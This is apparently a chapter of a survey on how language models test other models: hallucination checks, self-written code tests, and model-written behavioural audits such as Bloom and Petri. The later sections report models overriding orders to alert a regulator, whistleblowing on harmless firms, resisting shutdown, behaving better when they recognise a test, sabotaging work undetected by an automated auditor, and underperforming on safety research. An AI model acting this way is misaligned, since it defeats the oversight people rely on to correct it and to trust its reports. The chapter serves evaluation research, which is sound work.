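The courtroom method needs a conversation, but a tester can also look for contradictions with a fixed procedure. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes one called MetaQA. The target first gives a short answer, then rewrites it several times with the same meaning and several times with the opposite meaning. In separate requests, it then judges whether each version is true. If the original answer is right, the target should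 accept the rewordings and reject the negations.

Each judgement that goes the wrong way scores 1, each "not sure" scores 0.5, and each expected judgement scores 0. The average over all versions is the answer's score:

score = (points from rewordings + points from negations) ÷ number of versions

An answer counts as false if the score reaches a threshold, normally 0.5. Suppose the target rejects three of five rewordings, accepts two of five negations and is unsure about a third. The score is (3 + 2.5) ÷ 10 = 0.55, so the answer counts as false.

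Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT, a method that asks the same question repeatedly and checks whether the answers agree. When asked what percentage of the brain people typically use, the target answered 10%, a popular myth. It gave much the same answer when asked again, so SelfCheckGPT's score was only 0.2. But the target rejected the rewordings of its answer and accepted most of the negations, which gave a MetaQA score of 0.75. A model can apparently repeat a myth when answering a question and still recognise it as false when judging a statement.

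A faulty negation lowered the score. The target had written that 90% of the brain is typically unused, which restates the myth. The target correctly judged this statement to be false, but the formula counted that judgement as support for the myth.

With GPT-4o as the target, MetaQA's average F1 over three sets of questions was 0.58, compared with 0.40 for SelfCheckGPT. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, the scores were 0.44 and 0.21. MetaQA's F1 was 16% to 80% higher depending on the threshold, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.7. Its recall for GPT-4o was 0.50, so it missed half of the false answers. Yang and colleagues report that the procedure uses around 16 times as many tokens as the answer alone.

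### Questioning two texts

Translations and summaries are easier to check for consistency, because there is a source to compare them with. Raha, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Examination Framework*, have a model write ten questions from the source and ten from the output, all with the answer "yes". The model then tries to answer each question from the other text, with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". This gives three scores:

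coverage = 100 − % "I don't know" when the output answers the source's questions

conformity = 100 − % "no" when the output answers the source's questions

consistency = 100 − % "I don't know" when the source answers the output's questions

Low coverage suggests that the output leaves something out, low conformity suggests that it contradicts the source, and low consistency suggests that it adds something. For instance, if the source says that a patient takes aspirin daily and the summary doesn't mention aspirin, the summary-based answer to "Does the patient take aspirin?" is "I don't know", which lowers coverage.

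All the questions have the answer "yes" because models write other kinds badly. When Raha and colleagues allowed questions that the text could not answer, the model answered "I don't know" to only 22% of those when working from the same text, but it answered "yes" to 99% of the questions written to have that answer.

To see whether the mismatches point to real errors, Raha and colleagues compared them with errors that people had marked.

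| Material | Type of error | Errors marked by people | Share with a matching question |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese translations | affects meaning | 852 | 78% |
| English–Japanese translations | other, such as grammar or style | 2,316 | 23% |
| News summaries | all factual errors | 449 | 66% |

In the summaries, the method caught 35 of 38 wrong relations between things and 144 of 167 wrong names or other entities. It caught only 29 of 85 unclear or mistaken references, such as a pronoun that points to the wrong person.

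The translation figures are weaker evidence than they appear. DeepSeek-V3 ran the questioning and also decided which of the mismatches it found matched a human label and which human labels concerned meaning, and a lenient grader would find more matches. The figures also measure only how many known errors the questions covered, so a method with many false alarms could score just as well.

The method also depends on how well the model reads both languages. Five models disagreed about the answers to one another's questions at an average rate of 19.2 when the text was in Tigrinya, compared with about 2.5 for Japanese. Raha and colleagues therefore suggest translating such texts back into English and comparing the two English versions, although an error could then come from either translation.

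In this setting, the tester is checking whether the output is consistent with the source, so a faithful translation of a false statement should pass. When a target answers from memory, the tester wants to know whether the claim is true, and consistency is only indirect evidence of that.

### When consistency is a sign of truth

How much the evidence is worth depends on how often false claims survive the questioning. Let t be the share of claims that are true, and let a and b be the chances that a true claim and a false claim, respectively, are accepted. Then

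P(true, given that the examiner accepted it) = ta ÷ [ta + (1 − t)b]

ChatGPT examined its own PopQA claims, 46% of which were true. In a single examination, it accepted about 82% of the true claims and 23% of the false ones, so an accepted claim had about a 75% chance of being true. Consistent answers are evidence for a claim only to the extent that false claims lead to inconsistent answers. If ChatGPT had accepted false claims as often as true ones, an accepted claim would still have had a 46% chance of being true, however many questions it asked.

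Some kinds of error produce less consistent answers than others. Scientific American reports on a study in *Nature*, by Jannik Kossen and colleagues, of a method for detecting inconsistent answers. The study focuses on "confabulations", statements that are both wrong and arbitrary, rather than errors that come from false training data or faulty reasoning. A model trained on thousands of copies of the same myth will tend to give the same wrong answer each time.

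This limit may matter more as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors that a model repeats across many samples of the same question. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but at least as many repeated errors. All four types of detection method in the study struggled with the repeated errors. Suppose a small model makes 20 inconsistent errors and 10 repeated ones in 100 answers, and a larger model makes 5 and 10. The larger model is more accurate, but two-thirds of its errors are the kind that repeated questioning tends to miss, compared with one-third of the small model's.

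The repeated errors often differed from one model to another, and adding information from a second model's internal activations improved detection. This is a reason to use a different model as the examiner, provided the two don't share the error. But in the courtroom method the target supplies all the answers, so a second model with the right knowledge can help only by asking a question that leads the target to contradict itself, or by using what it knows when it gives the verdict.

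## Tests a model writes for its own programs

Anyone can run a program and see what it does, whereas in follow-up questioning a model has to judge whether a claim is true. A test of a program has an input, an expected output and a verdict, and researchers can check each separately. The rules of the task specify which inputs are allowed, a reference program supplies the correct output, and a computer reaches the verdict by comparing that output with the tested program's. This removes one source of bias because no model has to grade anything, but *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) warns that it isn't enough to make a comparison between models neutral.

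### A misread specification

Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts invoices "by date, newest first", but misreads this and sorts them oldest first. Given invoices from May, June and March, the program returns March, May, June. The model then writes a test with the same three invoices. Because of the same misreading, it gives March, May, June as the expected output, and the test passes. The expected output is the only faulty part of the test. Further tests based on the same misreading would pass too.

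A test writer who read the instruction independently would expect June, May, March, and the program would fail the test. A metamorphic relation can also expose the fault. A new invoice dated later than all the others should appear at the top of the list, but this program puts it at the bottom. Some valid relations would miss the fault. For example, shuffling the invoices beforehand should not change the result, and the faulty program passes that test. The relation has to involve the part of the specification that the model misread, and that misreading may lead the model to write the relation backwards.

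*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an engineering case in which Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same wrong interpretation in both its program and its tests' expected results. The program passed these tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks. Errors or unchecked assumptions shared by a program and its tests accounted for 71 (28.5%) of the self-testing failures in the study. Other tests were too weak. In one, GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement the test was supposed to measure, so a program that predicted no movement would have passed.

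A model's tests can also have gaps when it has read the task correctly. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a model's program correctly tied certain request keys to the user in every run, but its tests never tried this feature. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the keys to the login session instead, all the model's tests still passed, while an independent verifier caught the fault. *VerifierBench* (2026) found a similar problem in programs that models had written to check other programs. In eight of 16 cases, the model tried its checker only on solutions that the checker already accepted, so it never discovered that the checker was rejecting valid ones.

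### How often the expected output is wrong

In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 write a suite of ten tests for each problem in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of basic programming tasks. Between 91% and 98% of the inputs were valid, but only 77% to 90% of the expected outputs were correct, and only 44% to 59% of the suites had no wrong outputs. The mistakes seem to cluster on particular problems. On HumanEval, GPT-4o got 90% of its outputs right, and 59% of its suites had no wrong outputs, compared with the roughly one third that would be expected if its errors were spread at random.

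A test with a wrong expected output can make a correct program fail. About 88% of GPT-4o's first programs passed an extended set of HumanEval tests. If flawed test suites were equally common for correct and faulty programs, about 36 problems in every 100 would have a correct program that failed the model's tests, while only 12 would have a faulty program. The real number of correct programs that fail is probably lower, because a model is more likely to write bad tests for problems it can't solve. Even so, Chen, Tao and colleagues found that most programs that failed the models' own tests were correct, on both sets of problems.

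These false alarms can be harmful when a model uses its tests to repair its code. In one experiment, when a program failed a test, each model saw the input, the expected output and the actual output, and had two chances to revise the program. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed the extended HumanEval tests.

| Model | Before repair | After repair with correct tests | After repair with its own tests |
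|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 |

Self-written tests sometimes fail correct programs, which are then sent for repair, and all four models ended up with fewer working programs than they started with. Correct tests have an advantage because a correct program always passes them and is never sent for repair.

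On harder problems, a failed test is more likely to mean that the program is wrong. When GPT-4o was told only that its program had failed, its pass rate on competition problems of medium difficulty rose from 33% to 41% after one revision. The other three models made no overall gain on the competition problems. It was more reliable to leave out the expected output and show the models only how the program's variables changed as it ran. All four then did slightly better on the competition problems. GPT-4o's pass rate, for example, rose from 46.0% to 47.6% after two revisions.

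Newer models still rely too heavily on their own tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of real software projects. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one, and hidden tests checked the results. The agents tended to submit once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of an undetected mistake. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains. This rose to 59% when, after each failed request, they were told only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair the code. The agents could evidently fix some of their mistakes once a reliable check had flagged a failure.

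### Tests from a fresh reading or a second model

A model can sometimes get a fresh reading of a task by starting a new conversation, without a second model. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that models had written and asked five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to write tests for them. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty program, and 25% when it started a new conversation and saw only the task description. Both figures are low partly because the researchers selected for faults that were hard to find.

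Showing the model both the description and the program was hardly better than showing it the program alone. Asking it to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't help either. Tests written from the description detected more faults, and neither the number of tests nor the share of the code they ran could explain the difference. They did so even though they often triggered fewer faults, meaning they less often used an input on which the faulty program and a correct one gave different outputs. This suggests that their expected outputs were better. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), model-written tests detected at most about 30% of faults, even with a specification and inputs known to trigger those faults, which also points to expected outputs as the weak part.

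The best evidence on using a second model comes from *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of programs that go wrong after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. Models repaired the programs by choosing from a menu of code fragments. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old software, so the test writers supplied only inputs. Of the wrong repairs on the menu, 41% passed tests with ordinary inputs. That share fell to 7% when GPT-5.6-luna, which had read the release notes but not seen the program, added up to three inputs for each task.

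GPT-5.6-luna also marked inputs for which it thought the old output no longer applied. Leaving these out more than doubled the share of wrong repairs that went undetected, to 16%, because the marked inputs included many that revealed the update's effect. The model was therefore good at finding useful inputs but often misjudged what the correct output should be.

Four models wrote tests that the researchers could apply to every model's repairs. The table shows the percentage of each model's wrong repairs that passed each set of tests, using only the 21 tasks for which every model had written a valid test. Lower is better, and the figures for self-written tests are in bold.

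| Test writer | GPT-5.6-luna's repairs | Qwen3-8B's repairs | gpt-oss-20b's repairs | Qwen3.6's repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | **0** | 16 | 13 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | **14** | 18 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 26 | **27** | 2 |
| Qwen3.6 | 40 | 16 | 21 | **23** |

Self-written tests let through 16% on average and cross-written tests 19%, so there is no sign that a second model helps simply by being different. The writer's ability seems to matter more. GPT-5.6-luna's tests let through 8% on average, compared with 19% to 25% for the other three writers. After adjusting for the strength of each writer and repairer, as with METAL's results earlier, there is still no sign that a different model helps. GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen3-8B did better than predicted on their own repairs, and the other two did worse.

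The researchers made this comparison after seeing their main results, and each column covers only 30 to 70 wrong repairs. More importantly, the writers did not supply the expected outputs, so the experiment left out the kind of error in the invoice example. In another experiment, gpt-oss-20b wrote whole programs and tests with expected outputs. Nine wrong programs passed its tests, and one input the researchers had written from the release notes caught eight of them.

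*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that model-written tests miss more of the faults in human-written programs than in model-written ones. One would expect the opposite if models mainly overlooked their own kinds of mistake, but the human faults may just have been harder to find.

### Comparing programs written from paraphrases

Another approach avoids expected outputs by comparing several programs for the same task. An early system, CodeT (2022), had one model write many programs and many tests, and ranked programs higher if they agreed with each other and passed the tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses similar agreement to discard bad tests.

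Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, check a model's program without model-written tests by comparing it with other programs the model writes for the same task. Task descriptions with the same meaning should lead to programs that behave the same way. After writing a program from the original description, the model paraphrases the description several times and writes a new program from each paraphrase. An ordinary testing tool generates up to 20 inputs and runs all the programs on them. If more than half of the new programs produce different output from the original program on at least one input, the method reports the original as faulty.

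GPT-4 wrote 24 faulty programs for the 164 problems in HumanEval. With five paraphrases, the method caught 18 of them (75%) and wrongly flagged 12 of the 140 correct programs (8.6%). A developer would have to inspect 30 programs to find the 18 faulty ones. Entering the original description five times instead of paraphrasing it caught 58% of the faulty programs and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the correct ones, so the paraphrases helped, but most of the benefit came from generating several programs. Flagging a program after any disagreement raised detection to 83% and false alarms to 22%. These results cover only one model and one benchmark, and each faulty program changes the detection rate by about four percentage points.

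The method missed faults when the paraphrases were too similar. In one case, they did little more than replace "total quantity" with "total amount" or "total number", and all the programs contained the same mistake. In the invoice example, "put the most recent invoice at the top" might be different enough to prevent the misreading.

A paraphrase can also change the task. In one problem, the program had to remove all numbers occurring more than once, so that the list 1, 2, 2, 3 becomes 1, 3. In the paraphrases, the task was to eliminate duplicates, which most programmers would take to mean 1, 2, 3. The programs based on the paraphrases then outvoted a correct program. Wang and Zhu attribute such false alarms to similarity among the paraphrases, but here the change in meaning seems the more basic problem.

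### Relations that must hold

Some relations follow from what a program is for. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MR-COUPLER*, describe a tool that looks for related functions in a program and has a model write tests that connect them. For instance, encrypting a message and then decrypting it should return the original:

decrypt(encrypt(x)) = x

A test can check that decrypting an encrypted message returns the original message. This test fails if only the encryption function uses the wrong key, but it passes if both functions use the same wrong key. To filter out bad tests, one tool plants faults in copies of the program and runs each test with additional inputs on the original and the copies. It rejects tests that pass less often on the original than on the faulty copies. The remaining tests caught 44% of 50 real bugs.

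Optimisation problems offer stronger guarantees. *Falsification-Based Verification*, mentioned earlier for its provable relations, studies language models that turn a written problem into equations. A program called a solver then uses the equations to find the best plan. Suppose a company must deliver at least 100 parcels. Vans cost £2 per parcel and can carry at most 60 parcels, and bicycles cost £3 per parcel. The cheapest plan sends 60 parcels by van and 40 by bicycle, and costs £240.

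Raising the van capacity can never increase the minimum cost, because every plan that was possible before is still possible. Suppose a language model writes "at least 60" instead of "at most 60". The solver assigns all 100 parcels to vans, for £200. If the tester changes 60 to 120, the equations require 120 van deliveries and the cost rises to £240, which proves that the equations are wrong.

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* derives a set of such tests. One makes an option prohibitively expensive, which should give the same result as removing it. Another swaps all the figures for two interchangeable products, which should leave the best value unchanged. The tests flagged none of 326 correct sets of equations. An earlier method, which flags a set when a large change to a number barely affects the result, flagged 55% of them, often because the capacity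 it changed was not a limiting factor.

The table shows how often the tests caught faults the researchers had planted. The first column of results assumes the tester has a trusted description of the problem's structure. In practice there usually isn't one, and the second column uses only the structure of the equations under test.

| Planted fault | With a trusted structure | Without one |
|---|---|---|
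| Minimising instead of maximising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| Limit in the wrong direction | 73% | 50% |
| Missing limit | 43% | 0% |
| One number ten times too large | 39% | 39% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0% | 0% |
| Unnecessary limit that never matters | 0% | 0% |

Proofs explain the zero detection rates. Doubling every cost and revenue doesn't change which plan is best, so the tests can't detect this fault, but it is harmless. They also can't detect an extra limit if it doesn't affect the result at any tested value, although it could matter at other values. A missing limit goes unnoticed without a trusted structure because nothing in the equations shows that it should be there.

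Unit errors are harder to dismiss. If the van capacity is entered as 600 instead of 60, raising it still never increases the cost, so the equations behave like correct ones for a company with larger vans. Tests that change one number at a time can't detect this without outside information, but a test that swaps the figures for two interchangeable products can. Swap tests account for nearly all of the 39% in the table.

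The tests also caught 40% of 1,321 faulty sets of equations that happened to produce the correct best value and so would all have passed a check against an answer key containing only that value.

The proofs assume that the tester knows what each number means. In the trials with problems in ordinary language, a language model had to work out whether a number was a capacity, a requirement or a cost, so misreading was again a risk. On one benchmark, the tests flagged 155 of 562 sets of equations that gave the correct value. The researchers traced 77% of these flags to mislabelled numbers and found real defects in the rest. Skipping tests when a number's label conflicted with its use in the equations reduced the 155 flags to 13, but also lowered the share of wrong equations caught from 28% to 16%.

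## Scenarios that models write to test behaviour

A program's output can be checked against a correct output, or at least against a relation it has to satisfy, but flattery can't be checked this way. If a user shows a model a mediocre poem and the model calls it promising, that may be flattery, tact or an honest opinion. To tell which, a reader would want to see what the model says when the user asks for blunt criticism. Testing for flattery, deception or bias therefore requires creating a believable situation and judging the conversation afterwards, and models now do both.

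### From short questions to simulated conversations

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) was an early large attempt to have models write tests. The researchers asked a model to write short questions about a trait, such as statements that a person with a certain personality would agree with, and to supply the answer that would reveal the trait. A model then scored the drafts, and the researchers kept the best fits. People who checked samples found most of the questions relevant and usually agreed with the labels. Later critics objected that many questions were repetitive, badly worded or only loosely connected to the trait. Such questions also measure what a model says about itself, which may differ from what it does when given a task, such as handling someone's email.

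Newer tools put the target in a situation to see what it does. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that works in four stages. The researcher describes a trait in a few sentences and can add example conversations. A model expands this into a fuller account of what to look for, then writes scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the target. One trait they tested is "delusional sycophancy", which means encouraging a user's fantastical beliefs. In a scenario for this trait, the user might believe that he can talk to his pet by telepathy.

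Next, the model plays the user and also makes up the results whenever the target tries to use a tool, such as a search or an email program. Finally, a grader reads the transcript and scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the target showed the trait. The main result is the share of high scores:

elicitation rate = transcripts that score 7 or more ÷ all transcripts

Gupta and colleagues compared 16 models on four traits. Three of the traits were carrying out sabotage when instructed to, resisting shutdown, and favouring one's own work when asked to judge. Each model went through three sets of 100 conversations per trait, which made 19,200 conversations across all the models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote, played out and graded all the scenarios. The tests for the four traits took only a few days to develop.

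Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from scenario outlines that people wrote. The test writer, which Anthropic calls the auditor, fills in the details, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A grader then scores the transcript for many traits. Petri is meant for exploring what a model might do, and Bloom for measuring how often it shows a particular behaviour.

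The first version had 111 outlines, which Anthropic tried on 14 models. In some of them, the target works for a fictional company and finds evidence of wrongdoing in a pile of documents. Several targets tried to report the company to outsiders, and some did so even when its conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suspects that these targets were following the pattern of a familiar story. If so, their behaviour may have depended more on how the scenario was told than on concern about harm.

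Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of outlines to 181. With the third version, Anthropic combined Petri with Bloom and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI developer would control it. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

### Changing the test writer

Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom detects traits known to be present by instructing models to behave in ten odd ways and comparing them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished them in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model showed the trait about as often. The task was easier than a real investigation because the description given to Bloom was the same text used to instruct the target.

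The result also depends on which model plays the user. Gupta and colleagues had Opus 4.1 write scenarios for three of the odd traits and four models act them out. In one trait, the target grows more cheerful as the conversation goes on. With most of the models playing the user, the target instructed to show this trait scored about six points higher than the ordinary one on the ten-point scale. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the gap was one point, so a tester who relied on GPT-5 could easily have missed the trait. Opus 4.1 separated the targets best overall, but it had the advantage of having written the scenarios and graded the conversations.

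Models also write different scenarios from the same description. When models were asked for 100 questions to test political bias, nearly all of GPT-5's were neutral. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. A target model that shows bias only when a user provokes it would look balanced on GPT-5's questions.

The settings used to generate a test can change how models rank. Gupta and colleagues studied how strongly four Claude models favoured their own work, and measured how consistent the ranking was when they varied these settings. On a scale where 1 means an identical order every time and 0 means no agreement, consistency was 0.66 when they varied the number of example conversations, 0.63 when they varied the length of the test, and 0.38 when they varied how much the test-writing model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5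 was nearly always the least biased, but the order of the other three changed. One of those three, Opus 4.1, also wrote the tests, including the ones it took.

Petri 2.0 reduces dependence on one model by using two test writers, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and three graders. With 181 outlines, that gives 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each target. The published scores are averages over both writers and all three graders, so they don't show whether a target does better when a model from its own developer writes the scenario.

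*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what a test writer uncovers can depend on the material it receives, such as earlier transcripts or a real codebase. A model can also refuse to write tests. In the tests of whether targets go along with harmful requests, GPT-5.6 refused so often that its results cover only the version with a real codebase. Such refusals may leave testers with the fewest scenarios for the behaviour that worries them most.

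### Checking the grader against people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Agreement was strongest at the top and bottom of the scale, which suits a measure based only on whether a score reaches 7. But 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours is a small sample, and the researchers had refined the grading prompts by correcting these two models' mistakes, which probably improved the two models' results.

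GPT-5 often gave a different score when it graded the same transcript again, while the Claude models rarely did. Consistent scores are easier to compare, but they can still be wrong. A grader may also show self-preference, discussed in the next section.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, also checked how well a grader detects statements by the target that it is being tested. They labelled 65 transcripts by hand and found that a grader matched the labels better when it scored one trait per request than when it scored all the traits together. At least one grader had already flagged each of the 65 transcripts, so the sample can reveal false alarms but not remarks that all the graders missed. The researchers did not check the misbehaviour scores, which are the main product of a Petri test, against human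 judgement.

### Tests that look like tests

A target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In Petri 2.0, a second model therefore checks each of the test writer's messages and asks for a new version if something looks implausible. Anthropic's staff also rewrote many outlines, adding concrete names and places and making temptations less obvious. On Claude models, the two measures together produced a median drop of 47% in remarks about being tested. As an unwanted side effect, several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the temptation was now too well hidden for them to notice.

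A target can suspect a test without mentioning it, so *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) instead measures realism by showing a model one test transcript and one transcript of real use and asking it to pick out the test. The *realism win rate* is how often the model mistakes the test for real use. At 50%, the model does no better than guessing.

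The first five scenarios tempted a target to cheat on a programming task. When the test writer invented all the details, the win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the test writer could use real code, real tools and real system prompts, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The target, Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often in both cases. Real materials evidently can't do much when the situation itself is hard to believe. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, they left the win rate near zero when used alone. Rewriting the outline raised it to 15%, and adding the real materials then brought it to 19%.

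Realism also depends on the test writer's ability. Opus 4.5 wrote more realistic tests than the smaller Haiku 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 sometimes mistook real conversations for tests, especially those with harmful requests, so a scenario that looks like a test isn't necessarily badly written.

Ahlqvist and colleagues had the target help write its own test. Sonnet 4.6, the test writer, drafts each message or tool result. A copy of the target points out anything in the draft that looks artificial, the test writer revises it, and the target picks the most realistic version. The table shows the realism win rate on 149 scenarios with standard Petri and with this method, and how the average score for worrying behaviour changed.

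| Target | Standard Petri | With the target's criticism | Worrying behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |

The stronger models still recognised most of the tests. In a separate run with a different test writer, Haiku 4.5 was much easier to fool and mistook standard tests for real conversations 66% of the time. Newer models may recognise test scenarios that their predecessors found realistic.

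The last column does not mean that GPT-5.5 behaves well in real use and the other models badly. The revised tests were longer and less blunt for every target, and the targets had different weaknesses. In the standard version of one nutrition scenario, the user states many myths and insults the model, and Sonnet 4.6 corrects every myth. In the revised version, the user says only once that something feels unfair, and Sonnet 4.6 drops the most likely explanation and reassures the user instead. A grader looking for flattery would find it only in the second conversation, where it is clearly present.

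GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour in the standard tests was largely drastic action under pressure. In one scenario, it monitored emissions at a power station. In the standard version, readings had been falsified, GPT-5.5 had been ordered to stand down, and a false report was about to go to the regulator. GPT-5.5 overrode its orders and alerted the regulator. In the revised version, emissions stayed within the permitted limits and the manager was available, so GPT-5.5 sent one authorised alert and left the other decisions to management. Sonnet 4.6's revised version did build up to a crisis, and Sonnet alerted the regulator. Their scores are hard to compare because the two models in effect took different tests.

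The criticism can also lead a test away from its purpose. A grader scored how closely each test followed its outline, and for GPT-5.5 the average fell from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-5.5 took the test's specific aim into account in only about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made Opus 4.8 the critic and kept GPT-5.5 as the target, the tests followed their outlines much more closely. That trial used only ten scenarios, chosen because they had drifted most. On scenarios that had not drifted, the gains in realism remained.

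Making tests more realistic can also mean finding less misbehaviour. For a similar cost, the test writer could have 235 turns instead of 30 and make several attempts at each scenario. The most worrying of those attempts showed more misbehaviour than the tests revised for realism, but looked much less like real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues prefer the longer tests for current models because they think these models rarely adapt their behaviour to a test. If that changes, they would prefer the realistic tests.

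Dish, an add-on for Petri, makes the target's surroundings more realistic instead of the messages. It runs the target inside software that programmers use, such as Claude Code. On coding scenarios, this raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but by no more than three percentage points for four other targets. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the tools are real but the test writer still makes up most of their results, which may be one reason the gains were small.

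### The style a model leaves behind

Some of what gives a transcript away may be the style of the model that produced it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, studied this with a six-by-six crossed design. They took real coding sessions in which people had worked with one of six models, about 50 for each combination, and had all six models read them. Each reader answered two questions about whether the session was a test or real use. Li and colleagues then split the variation in the answers into parts:

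answer = overall average + effect of the generating model + effect of the reader + effect of the pairing + remaining variation

The generating model explained 11.25% of the variation, the reader 27.08% and the pairing of the two 3.21%. All the sessions were real, so ideally the generating model would have made no difference. Every reader found the sessions with Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Readers showed little sign of trusting their own developer's models more. Their scores averaged 0.50 for those models and 0.52 for others, where 1 means that the reader called every session a test.

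People may bring different tasks to different models, which could explain the difference. To check, Li and colleagues cut each session down to the user's first message and the model's first reply. Sessions with Opus 4.5 scored 0.57 and those with GPT-5.4 scored 0.72. When each reader's own reply replaced the original one, the scores were 0.49 and 0.41. The tasks people gave Opus 4.5 looked slightly more like tests, but its style of reply made its sessions look less like tests overall than GPT-5.4's.

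All the scores, including those for GPT-5.4's sessions, fell when the readers supplied the replies. Models may find their own replies natural, in which case the comparison overstates how artificial the original replies were. The small gap between developers in the main experiment suggests that this effect is modest.

These results apply only indirectly to written tests, because the six models had produced the assistant's side of real sessions, whereas a test writer produces the user's messages and the tool results. A model's style would probably still show there, but the experiment did not measure that. The results apply more directly to comparisons between tests and real conversations. If the real conversations come from a different model, a reader may be responding to the difference in style. Kissane and colleagues saw no notable effect on the win rate when they changed the target from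 Sonnet 4.5 to DeepSeek V3.2, though they ran only ten tests with each.

Li and colleagues also measured how easily models recognise 13 existing benchmarks as tests. Petri's scenarios were the least recognisable, yet three leading models still classified them as tests about 83% of the time on average. The figure was over 90% for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but only about 62% for GPT-5.4, which often classified Petri scenarios as serving a practical purpose. These rates come from asking the models directly, and a target model may recognise a test far less often when it isn't prompted to consider the question.

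### Can a model be trusted to look for misbehaviour?

Even if a grader and people agree about the same transcripts, the test writer may have missed the scenarios that matter. Anthropic tested the whole process on three models that were secretly sabotaging work. Its automated auditor, working alone, identified only one of them. A human auditor who also reviewed some of the material by hand caught the other two, and put the chance that the saboteurs were acting deliberately above 97%. The same person gave harmless models less than a 50% chance of being saboteurs, so the auditor was not simply suspicious of every model. Three saboteurs are too few to estimate the automated auditor's success rate with any precision, but a clean report from it would have been poor evidence of safety.

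A test writer may miss a saboteur because it lacks the ability to catch one, but it could also be withholding effort. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse on work framed as safety research and didn't disclose it was doing so. Writing tests for misbehaviour is safety research, so a test writer with the same tendency could produce weak scenarios that make the target look safer than it is.

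## When a model grades its own answers

In several of the tests described so far, the target also graded its own work. For example, when Claude Opus 4 wrote texts, translated them and graded the translations, the grading accounted for most of its advantage over its competitors. Such an advantage suggests self-preference, a grader's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, though the model's answers may also be better than the others, or the grader may be lenient to everyone.

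Suppose a model gives its own essay 8 out of 10 and a competitor's essay 6. If experienced teachers would give the same grades, the model's grades are right. If they would give 6 and 4, the model graded both essays two points too high. If they would give both essays 6, the model favoured its own.

### Proofs graded by people and by models

Dekoninck and colleagues compared human and model grades on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a competition in which high-school students write proofs. The table shows the scores that people and three models gave to those three models' proofs, with the scores each model gave its own proofs in bold.

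| Author of the proofs | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | **85.7%** | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | **58.9%** | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | **95.8%** |

Gemini overrated its own proofs by 11.3 points and Claude's by 19.1, so leniency explains its grading better than self-preference does. Claude overrated its own proofs by 11.9 points and Gemini's by 6.0, which is consistent with self-preference. But Gemini also overrated Claude's proofs more than any others, so Claude's proofs may contain mistakes that a lenient grader tends to miss.

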